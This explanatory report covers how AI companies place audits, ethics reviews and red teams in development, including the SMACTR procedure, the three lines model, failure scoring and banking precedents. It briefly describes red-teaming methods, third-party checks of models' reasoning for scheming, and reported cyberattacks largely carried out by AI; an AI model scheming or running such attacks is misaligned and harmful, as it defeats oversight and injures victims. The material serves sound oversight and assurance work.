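# Where companies place AI auditing, ethics review and red teaming in development

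## The three kinds of check and where they can sit

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use three main kinds of check to find errors, unfairness and danger in their systems: audits, ethics reviews and red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system. A company can run any of these checks while building a system or after customers have begun to use it. The checkers may answer to the head of a product, a research director, the legal department, a central office or the board of directors. Some can stop a launch, while others can only give written advice. Both the arrangements and the terms used for them vary widely between companies.

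### Audits, ethics reviews and red teams

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a documented finding. The idea comes from finance. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors give investors audited accounts. For AI, the criteria can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the developer's management and quality controls. For a lending model, an auditor doing the first kind might measure how often it refuses applicants from each district, and one doing the second might ask who approved it and whether they had read the test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues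 (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the most capable systems to do both, with access to information that companies keep private.

An auditor needs a clear expectation to compare the system with, so a product can meet every criterion and still be a bad idea. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that comparing a system with a set expectation does not always leave room for open-ended questions about the consequences of using the system at all.

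Ethics reviewers assess whether and how a company should build or release a system, judging by principles that go beyond the law. They usually sit on a committee or in a small specialist team, and they produce a recommendation, a set of conditions or a refusal. The practice draws heavily on the boards that protect human subjects in medical and social research. Those boards weigh harm to the people in a study rather than harm to society. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR* (2021), tries to fill that gap. According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), Microsoft Research started a similar review programme in 2013, and Google DeepMind started a review committee in 2019.

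In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The name comes from Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In a typical exercise, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), testers first define what the attacker wants and can do. A program then generates many attacks, and human experts look for the multi-step attacks it misses. The testers read the full record of the system's actions and turn each successful attack into a test for later versions. The exercise produces a list of failures but has no natural pass mark, because a team that finds nothing may have tested a sound system or may have run out of time.

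In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) think that AI companies have narrowed red teaming too far. They say it was meant to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it, and attacking a finished model comes too late for that. Their broader version overlaps with ethics review. The checks can mix in other ways too. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that an ethics board could itself commission an audit or a red team.

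### Who carries out an audit

In a first-party audit, the builder's own staff do the work. In a second-party audit, the builder hires a contractor, and in a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the builder. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, gives examples of each. Twitter's in-house team for machine-learning ethics was a first-party auditor. The consultancy ORCAA was a second-party auditor when it audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. The news organisation ProPublica was a third-party auditor when it analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

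In-house auditors can see the code and the data, and they know the colleagues who could fix a problem. Their companies seldom publish what they find, or whether anyone acted on it. Outside auditors can publish but often struggle to get access.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. For Raji and colleagues, a second party can be a customer checking that a supplier has kept to its contract, and journalists do not conventionally count as auditors. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts another team in the same company as a second party. A reader therefore learns little from the label alone, and it helps to ask who paid, what the auditor could see and who controlled publication. When the hiring-software firm pymetrics marketed a study as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter that the firm had funded the study and its employees had co-written it.

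### From idea to withdrawal

The usefulness of a check depends on what the company can still change when the result arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of general-purpose AI into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring and updating a system in use. Majumdar and colleagues cover a longer span, from the idea for a system to its retirement. In practice the stages overlap.

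While a system is only an idea, the company can still change everything about it, including whether to build it. Reviewers can ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might misuse the result. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners who compared several AI concepts side by side rejected some of them mainly on ethical grounds, before anyone had spent money on them. Stanford withholds grant money until researchers complete its review, and 58% of the researchers who answered its surveys and interviews felt that the review had influenced their design. This is self-reported, and a university grant differs from a product launch. Early reviewers also have nothing to test, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) documents that ethics staff have trouble persuading product teams with speculative harms.

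While gathering data, the team can drop a source, look for people missing from the records, or filter harmful material. Filtering earlier is not always better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that supports removing toxic text before training, and research that opposes it because a model that has seen such text may be easier to correct afterwards.

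Training makes these choices expensive to reverse. The first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a company that later finds a flaw in its data may have to repeat the phase at great cost. It can still do a lot in post-training, when developers use examples and rewards to adjust the model's behaviour, typically alternating between adjusting and testing.

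By the time of the final tests, a company's practical options are to add filters, remove tools, narrow the permitted uses or postpone the launch. It could still abandon the project, but it has already spent the money and probably announced a launch date. Good results in these tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can patch or withdraw it after release, but it cannot recall the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them. Companies also use some systems internally before launching them publicly, or without ever doing so, and a check tied to launch day misses that use.

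After release, the company learns from real users and can partly retrain the model or change the software around it. Each change also makes earlier checks more out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and a system that passes red teaming at launch may fail after an upgrade. If a product changes every month, a check after one version's release also comes before the next version's release, so the two placements overlap.

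Withdrawing a system stops further harm but does not undo decisions people have already made with it. The company can still decide what happens to the stored data, how users move to a replacement, and whether the next team gets a record of what went wrong.

### Timing, reporting line and force

For each check, a company chooses when it happens, whom the checker reports to, and how much force the result has. The reporting line is the chain of managers who oversee the checker and set the checker's budget, pay and promotion. The result's force depends on whether the check is an advisory review, a gate or a veto. An advisory review leaves decision-makers free to accept or reject the findings. A gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until a named person or body approves. A veto is a power to stop a project that would otherwise go ahead. If a reviewer is busy or unsure and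 makes no decision, the project is held at a gate but goes ahead if the reviewer has only a veto.

A check that comes early in development can still be weak. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Outside investigators who examine systems already in use have no formal power over the builder, yet Raji and colleagues credit their work with lawsuits, recalls and radical redesigns. In those cases the pressure on builders came from courts, regulators and publicity.

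A check can also be binding without being independent. An engineering team may be required to run every known attack against a new version before shipping it, but the people who write the tests may be the same people who want to ship. In the public bodies studied in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), some governance staff outside the project teams held veto rights, and interviewees often described relations between compliance and project teams as adversarial.

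The three choices are formally separate but depend on each other. A reviewer may never use a veto against someone who controls their promotion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that an outside board's power depends on who can overrule or disband it. Google, for example, shut down its external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it.

Reporting lines usually lead to one of a few senior posts. Titles and duties vary, but roughly:

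- A head of safety leads testing for severe harms and work on safeguards, often within research.
- A head of responsible AI turns the company's principles into rules and runs ethics review of its products.
- A chief AI officer directs AI strategy, and may end up both promoting AI and checking it.
- A chief risk or compliance officer tracks risks or legal duties across the whole company.
- A chief audit executive leads the internal audit function, which reports to the board on whether risk management and controls work.
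- A board committee is a group of directors who oversee risk and can question senior executives about it.

The three lines model, borrowed from finance, divides risk work among the teams that build systems, the staff who set rules and challenge those teams, and independent internal audit. Many companies divide the work less clearly. In decentralised ones, according to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), strategy, risk, legal and engineering teams share oversight, often with no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project. Flores, in *A multistage, interdisciplinary approach to AI assessments*, favours several small specialist reviews over one large one, but concedes that they can slow approval and leave a project's sponsor with confusing advice. Flores proposes a governance council to coordinate the reviews and set deadlines.

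### An invented example: the hiring assistant

Suppose a software firm sells an assistant that ranks job applicants. (The firm and all the figures here are invented.) The firm trained the assistant on past hiring decisions by its first customers, whose managers tended to reject people with a career gap of a year or more. The assistant has learned to mark down applicants with such gaps, more of whom are women than men.

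Say the firm relies on a yearly audit after release. The assistant launches in January, and a contractor reviews the results in December. The assistant shortlisted 30% of 60,000 men and 21% of 60,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.7, below the minimum of 0.8 that the firm had set. At the men's rate, 5,400 more women would have been shortlisted. The firm can now retrain the assistant or withdraw it, but employers have already filled the jobs. The contractor does have a year of data on real use, which no earlier reviewer could have had. The contractor can see from the logs that recruiters read only the first ten names, so tiny differences in score lead to rejections.

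Now suppose the firm reviews the assistant during development instead. At the idea stage, a reviewer asks what will count as a good applicant, and "someone past managers chose" is a worrying answer. At the data stage, the reviewer compares applicants with and without career gaps and finds the pattern in an afternoon. The team spends three weeks building a better training set, which fixes the flaw before it affects any applicant. Before launch, red teamers submit pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. Social scientists have long tested human employers this way. In one experiment that Mökander describes, résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

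That outcome depends on the other two choices. If the reviewer answers to a product head who has promised customers a January launch, and the review is only advisory, the assistant may ship with a flaw the review has already documented. A December audit that goes to a board committee with the power to pull the product would then be the stronger check. The early reviewer might also not think to check career gaps, or a June update that includes a new customer's records might bring the pattern back. Early detection does happen, though. Amazon made news in 2018 for abandoning a planned hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

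### Why placement is hard to study

Evidence on placement comes in several kinds. Design proposals describe how a check should work, and company documents record who formally holds which powers. Reorganisations allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Interviews and surveys show what staff experience. Experiments can isolate a single factor, such as who pays the auditor, though usually in settings that differ from a real AI company. Legally required audits show what firms do when they have no choice, and incident reports identify problems that earlier checks missed or managers ignored.

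The effect of a review's placement is hard to judge because companies do not assign reviewers at random. A firm whose leaders worry about safety may review early, give reviewers more power and also build more carefully, so a good record would not prove that the placement was responsible. Counting the problems found doesn't help much, because a competent review finds more of them than a poor one, and the harm it prevents leaves no public trace. Outsiders also know little about how developers evaluate and safeguard their most advanced models, especially those they use only internally.

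In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can take influence away from ethics bodies while leaving them formally in place. That seems plausible, but the study relies on governance documents, public statements and published reports, which can show that a committee exists far more easily than they can show whether it ever changed a launch.

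## A proposal for auditing throughout development

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, January 2020) set out the best-known design for auditing an AI system before release. It describes a procedure that a company's own staff could follow from the first product proposal to the decision to launch. The procedure is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (an "artifact" is usually a document), testing and reflection. Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that counts Google among its partners, and the other eight authors worked at Google.

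### The case against waiting for outsiders

By 2020 outsiders had carried out the AI audits that drew the most public attention. In one, researchers tested commercial facial analysis systems and found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues credit such work with raising awareness, but they argue that outsiders tend to test systems already on the market. By the time they report, the system has harmed people and the company can only react. Outsiders also see only the system's outputs, because companies guard training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. They can therefore show that a system fails for some group, but they struggle to identify which development decision caused the failure.

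An auditor inside the company can see the data and talk to the engineers while the design can still change, and can recommend dropping the project. Raji and colleagues want auditing kept separate from ordinary quality testing, because a system can do exactly what its makers specified and still cause harm. They compare such a system to a power plant that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings.

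Timing and access are separate problems. A company could open its training data to an outside auditor before launch, or have its own staff audit a product that has been on sale for years. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) acknowledges that outside audits can happen before release, and objects to late ones because harm spreads while fixes are slow to arrive. That is a reason to audit early, whoever does the audit. The only reason to prefer employees is their access, and this reason would weaken if companies gave outside auditors access too.

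A late audit can still change a design, as the recalls and redesigns that followed outside investigations show. But a change to the next version comes too late for people the current one has already affected.

### Borrowings from older industries

The team took checklists from aerospace, along with the practice of tracing each feature back to a written requirement and a method for listing possible failures in advance. They advise against yes/no checklist questions, which encourage box-ticking, and prefer that engineers describe how they assessed a risk.

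SMACTR takes the idea of intended use from makers of medical devices. A tongue depressor and a Popsicle stick are nearly identical, but only the depressor is a medical device. Similarly, an algorithm that finds cats in pictures carries very different risks if someone uses it to find tumours. US law also requires device makers to document how they design and test a product. They keep the evidence in a design history file, and SMACTR includes an equivalent for algorithms.

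Finance offered a model of access, because internal auditors there can typically see any person or record they need. It also offered a warning, because auditors kept checking by hand, "around the computer", after companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s. Companies built controls more thoroughly into the accounting systems themselves only after a scandal and a new law in the 1970s, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly.

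These industries write detailed requirements before they build anything, whereas AI teams work in fast cycles and often have no written requirements for an auditor to trace. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this, and much of their procedure consists of producing the missing documents.

### The five stages

To illustrate the procedure, the team invented a consultancy, Company X, with two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in its photo booths, and the other wants a tool for screening possible cases of child abuse.

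In **scoping**, auditors ask what the system is for and whom it might harm, but hardly examine the system itself. The product team gives them its requirements and a statement of the company's ethical principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers effects on people's communities, health and rights. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. The results determine where the audit will look for problems. The photo booth seems to risk little more than annoying customers, while a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or split up a family.

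During **mapping**, auditors work out who is building the system, how, and what could go wrong. They interview engineers and managers, then list the people involved and map the development process. The interviews matter because decisions that each look sensible, such as the choice of a dataset, can combine badly. Interviews can also expose value judgements inside technical targets, such as whether the screening tool should err towards false alarms or missed cases. The auditors use what they learn to start a list of possible failures and decide which to test first. For the photo booth, the list includes failures affecting people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

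During **artifact collection**, auditors use a checklist to see whether the product team has written the documents it should have. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains where a dataset came from and what it contains. If something is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or require the product team to do so. They then decide whether the review can begin. The booth's detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The dataset's gender balance looks reasonable, but about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and 86% fall into one of two skin-tone groups.

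In the **testing** stage, the auditors check whether the system meets the principles. They attack it with inputs chosen from the list of failures, which is a form of red teaming. For the booth, they might use images designed to confuse the detector. For the screening tool, they would try varied family profiles to see whether the model had learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They record the results in a chart that rates each risk high, mid or low, so the company can see which problems to deal with first.

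**Reflection** leads to the decision on release. The auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also assemble the design history file and write a summary report for the company's leaders. Company X could approve the photo booth after retraining the detector on more varied faces, making the automatic camera optional and telling customers how the booth stores their images. It might stall or cancel the child abuse screening tool.

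The photo booth case is more instructive because a product that looked harmless turned out to exclude some of its users. Neither case shows that auditors would find such flaws in practice, since the authors invented the clients and chose what the audits would uncover. They published completed templates for the booth, but not experimental results, interview transcripts or a final report.

Under SMACTR, management decides whether to release or abandon a system, and auditors inform that decision. The review is therefore advisory unless a company makes passing the last stage a condition of release. Raji and colleagues do not cover how a company should pick the systems to audit, and they say little about whom the auditors should report to. By contrast, in the internal audit function described in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the board or one of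 its committees approves the audit plan.

### Scoring possible failures

The method for listing failures is called failure modes and effects analysis. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the US military set it out in 1949 and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. NASA teaches a software version that begins while a project is still being designed. Engineers list all the ways each component can fail and trace each failure through the system to see what damage it would do. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method on the ethical risks of large-scale AI products.

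Many versions score each failure, often from 1 to 10, for likelihood, severity and detectability, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a likelihood scale that runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. The journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, scores failures in a system that analyses medical scans. A hardware fault is rare and easy to notice, so it gets 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. An unreliable model gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, mostly because its mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

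The table below applies the method to the invented hiring assistant from the previous section, with invented scores.

| Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down career gaps | Qualified applicants, more of them women, miss interviews | 7 | 8 | 9 | 504 |
| Shows one customer's records to another | Applicants lose their privacy | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
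| Misreads a scanned résumé | A good applicant ranks last | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Stops working for a day | Recruiters rank applicants by hand | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The career-gap problem ranks highest because it is common and recruiters never see the people it pushes down the list. Better training data might cut its likelihood score to 2 and the product to 126. If the team also ran the red teamers' paired applications on every update, the detectability score might fall to 2 as well, and the product to 28. A yearly audit would lower the detectability score much less, since the fault could run for months before anyone looked.

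The privacy breach is the most severe failure in the table, yet it scores less than a fifth as much as the career-gap problem. The product only helps a team decide what to look at first. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warn that it does not measure safety and that nobody should use a cut-off to declare a risk acceptable. The scores are also matters of opinion. Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* tells team members to average their scores when they differ by one category, and to discuss larger differences until everyone agrees. Raji and colleagues use a simpler chart with only severity and likelihood.

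A more serious weakness is that the method works upwards from individual parts, so it can miss ethical failures that arise from the system as a whole, as *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* points out. For instance, when recruiters ignore everyone below the tenth name, no component of the hiring assistant has failed. SMACTR's interviews and "what if" questions are meant to catch such problems.

### How well the argument holds up

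The best practical evidence for the method comes from medicine. Liu and colleagues adapted SMACTR for hospitals and described an audit of a system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The system was wrong in only 2.5% of cases overall. While reviewing each error, the auditor noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints, then labelled every such case in the test data and found an error rate of 50% among them. If further monitoring confirmed the problem, a hospital could stop using the system for those patients.

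The auditor had the model, the test data and the development documents, which fits the argument that access lets an auditor see more. But this was academic research, so while it shows what an auditor with that access can find, it doesn't show whether a company employee could press the same finding if it threatened to delay a launch.

Early fixes are plausibly cheaper, though Raji and colleagues don't estimate the savings. Early audits also take time and effort. The paper describes the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is hard to reconcile with the hurry AI companies are usually in.

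The authors acknowledge that "internal auditors necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit," and they worry that audits could become exercises in managing a company's reputation. Part of their answer is a fixed procedure. They cite surveys of tax compliance in which companies were more willing to respect an audit that followed a settled method. A fixed procedure also makes a skipped step visible in the audit file, but only to people who read the file, and outsiders seldom can.

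The procedure also doesn't define acceptable performance. If a system makes more mistakes for one group than another, Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal the error rates must be, but leave the threshold for later work. Until someone sets one, the managers who want to launch can decide that the gap is tolerable. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal audits were only one part of the wider system of checks that kept risk down in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals.

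Even a small update can make an audit out of date, because changing one part of a machine learning system's data or model can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Raji and colleagues recommend attacking products after launch as well and adding the results to the list of failures. Liu and colleagues go further by including planning for the next audit as a step in the procedure.

### What later researchers and companies did with it

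Some later work tries to make the framework usable by outsiders. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) incorporates it into a process for independent assessors. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) had to work with only part of the social network's code and without the help from engineers that SMACTR relies on. It lists the points where the investigation could go no further, in place of the maps and documents an internal auditor would have put together.

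*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates SMACTR as relatively mature in its approach to auditing but low on gathering evidence, because most of the evidence consists of documents. The paper proposes continuous, largely automated checking instead. That would suit systems that change every week, but software cannot easily replace an interview about why a team chose its data.

People inside and outside the original team have since developed failure analysis further. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which Andrew Smart of the original team co-wrote, found that such methods can give structure to ethical risk assessment but are hard to fit into the fast pace of machine-learning work. The self-driving truck company Torc presented an open-source template in its *ML FMEA Transcript* (2025). A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, adds a "Step Zero" in which engineers define the problem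 and consider hazards of the whole system before examining its parts. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes trials of a related method in several organisations. The analysts recorded even the issues they rated as no risk, so that others could question those ratings later.

Companies have adopted similar practices piecemeal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, describes steady growth in internal policies, checklists and audits, with leading firms building ethical criteria into product development. Developers of the most capable models make few such commitments in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found internal audit "almost entirely absent" from them. No company, including Google, appears to have published an account of taking a real product through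 all five SMACTR stages, though some may have completed them privately.

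## Proposals for auditors who are independent of the builders

Raji and colleagues left open whom an auditor should answer to. An engineer who audits a colleague's model may need that colleague's help the following week. Several other proposals start from this problem, and most borrow from banks and listed companies, where some of the people who check risks have no part in the business that creates them.

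### The three lines model

Under the three lines model, the people who build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks, and risk, legal and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Both groups belong to management and answer to the chief executive. Internal auditors, who check the work of both, answer to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

Nobody knows exactly where the three lines of defense model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) mentions theories that it originated in the military, sport or quality control. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators started recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals from 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it.

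Applied to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, Schuett's version looks roughly like this:

| Group | Who belongs to it | What they do about a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Builders (first line) | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer | Train it, test it and put safeguards in place |
| Risk staff (second line) | The risk team under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team | Write rules and templates, give advice, question the builders' risk assessment |
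| Internal audit (third line) | The chief audit executive and a small team | Check whether the testing and questioning worked, and tell the board |
| Outsiders | Audit firms, independent testers and regulators | Give a view that does not come from the company's own staff |

Red teams have no fixed place in this scheme. Schuett suggests that internal audit could hire one, before or after release, to check whether the builders and risk staff had missed anything. But builders also attack their own systems to find faults. The attacks may be identical, so a red team's role depends on who orders them and who reads the results. A red team that reports to the research lead is helping to build the model, while one that reports to the chief audit executive is testing whether the research lead's own checks worked.

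Ethics reviewers are also hard to place. Their work of advising and challenging resembles that of risk staff, but Schuett warns that ethics, policy and technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management and would mostly leave it to a proper risk team. An ethics board could share the work of internal audit if it were independent of management but still part of the company. Lawyers count as builders if they decide whether a product complies with the law, but as risk staff if they only write opinions.

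### The case for an internal audit function

In a later paper, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that these companies are missing the group that reports to the board. Public information from 2024 showed no sign of an internal audit function at any frontier developer. (Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, does have one, but Schuett found that such teams at large technology companies often neglect AI's risks to society.)

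Schuett argues that most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. Schuett cites OpenAI, where directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

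Auditors could also look for weaknesses in the company's testing. The people who test a model during training are often its builders, who may play down a worrying result without meaning to. An auditor could sit in when the team discusses results, ask why it didn't run certain tests, and check how well laboratory results predict the model's behaviour in use.

The same applies to the company's safety framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on release. Several frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are too weak for what the model can do. A pause would cost a lot of money, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor could attend their meetings, interview them and read their documents to check whether they were assessing the safeguards seriously or only completing the required steps.

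Schuett also suggests that internal audit could take reports from whistleblowers, which is a less usual role for it. For example, an engineer might believe that a model is dangerous while the research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

### Friction, cost and thin evidence

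Schuett concedes that auditors would annoy people and slow down work. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. An internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and redoing the work could have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that haste is expensive too, citing the loss of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because an auditor of risk management might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration.

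Managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both AI and internal audit, so a company would have to train AI specialists in auditing or auditors in AI. Critics in finance add that the three lines model is bureaucratic and costly, and creates a false sense of security because everyone assumes someone else is in charge.

There is little evidence that any of this reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model works. Some research covers internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had no audit, but a manager's impression of risk can be wrong. Other studies connect internal audit with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but auditors have long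 experience with fraud and have barely begun to look for dangerous abilities in an AI model. Firms with the three lines in place have still had scandals, which may mean that the three lines model fails or that those firms applied it badly.

The intuition behind several lines is that a flaw has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Take an illustration with invented figures. Let *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃* be the chances that the builders, the risk staff and internal audit each miss a flaw, and let *s* be the chance that the flaw sits in a blind spot all three share. Then the chance that it gets through is

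*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m₁* × *m₂* × *m₃*

Suppose each group misses 30% of flaws outside the shared blind spot. With no shared blind spot, only 2.7% of flaws get through. If the shared blind spot contains 10% of flaws (*s* = 0.1), 12.4% get through. A fourth check of the same quality would lower that only to 10.7%, while halving the shared blind spot would lower it to 7.6%.

Builders, risk staff and auditors may share blind spots. Risk staff may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. If the auditors read the same test report, all three groups will miss a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. An auditor who can run different tests or talk to different people is therefore more useful than one who only reads that report. Each group can also miss more as a company adds checks. Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams might assess risks less carefully if they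 expect an ethics board to do it.

### What to audit, and how often

Gomez and colleagues, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss what internal auditors would do throughout the year rather than whether companies should have them. They wrote partly for companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance. A company has to decide what the auditors examine, how often they do so, who employs them and what they are allowed to see.

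On scope, the choice is between the model itself, the technical and security systems around it, and the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly the findings go out of date and how much each audit gets in the way of a release:

| What auditors examine | Typical question | Findings go out of date | Slows release | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves? | Quickly | A lot | High |
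| Surrounding systems | Would staff notice misuse, or an attempt to steal the model? | At a medium rate | Somewhat | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | A little | Low |
| All of these | Do decisions match what the model can do? | Slowly | Somewhat | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons for them are sensible. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, so a good audit result may mean little three months later. Logging and access controls change less often, and the rules about who may approve a release change even less often. A model audit also directly delays a launch if the auditor wants the tests run again.

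Governance audits are the cheapest and last the longest, but they examine the danger least directly. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a known weakness that nobody had patched, although the company had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents. A governance audit could have found those documents in order. This is why Gomez and colleagues see value in combining levels of audit, expecting one level to reveal problems in another or make up for them. That seems optimistic for a newly discovered attack on a model, which an audit of committee minutes would not reveal.

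In most industries, internal auditors look at high-risk areas about once a year and at low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at about 110 days. At that pace, if an auditor examines a model on its release day and returns a year later, the company will have released new models on days 110, 220 and 330, and the audited model will have been its newest for only 30% of the year. The 110-day figure rests on a 2024 source and is probably too long for the busiest developers now. If a company released a model every 30 days, it would release 12 between audits, and the audited model would be its newest for 8% of the year.

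An audit of the approval procedure would stay valid for longer, provided the company kept that procedure. Fast growth can disrupt the procedure too. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and growth on that scale can bring new departments and new chains of command.

Quarterly audits would help, but safety staff would have to interrupt their own work to answer questions. Gomez and colleagues would reserve these audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. They also suggest unscheduled reviews when something unexpected happens. Unscheduled reviews take six to eight weeks, so a company that released a model every month would replace the one under review before the auditor had finished. Continuous automated checks would be faster and suit things a computer can log, such as who opened which file, but someone would have to audit the checks themselves.

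The audit plan can also become outdated. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor following a plan from the previous winter could have spent those months on something less urgent.

### Who does the audit, and what they may see

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm for all audits, or use both. In-house auditors can follow a problem until someone fixes it and work inside the company's security systems, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own company impartially. Auditors who come from the safety teams may also end up checking controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before former safety researchers audit their own earlier work.

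An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods, but the company must either share more secrets or give the firm too little information to work with. Some firms also sell consulting to the companies they audit. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists when needed, which would let the most sensitive material stay with a few employees. The arrangement can change over time. For example, the British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

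Auditors in ordinary companies expect to see whatever they ask for. At a frontier developer this could itself be dangerous, since a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence by what an auditor can conclude from it:

- Organisation charts, board minutes and policies show what the company intends to do.
- Written procedures and system documents show whether its controls could work as designed.
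- Interviews, incident records and walkthroughs show whether people follow the procedures. Auditors of Boeing's 737 MAX programme found proper procedures that staff systematically ignored.
- Test results, logs, code and the model itself show whether the technical safeguards work.

Without the last kind, an auditor can't vouch for the model at all. Compromises include secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. OpenAI gave the testing organisation Apollo Research limited access to the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models so that Apollo could look for signs of scheming. If even this is too risky, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to state plainly that the conclusion rests on partial evidence.

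### The precedent in banking

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and they have long had people other than the developers check these models. For years the main reference in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get the model changed.

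The regulators thought this required incentives, competence and influence. The validators who checked a model should generally not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passed. They should understand the mathematics and the business. They also needed explicit authority to challenge developers, and a boss senior enough to get problems fixed. Validators were to start work before the bank first used a model and review it at least once a year. If they found serious faults, the bank was to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly.

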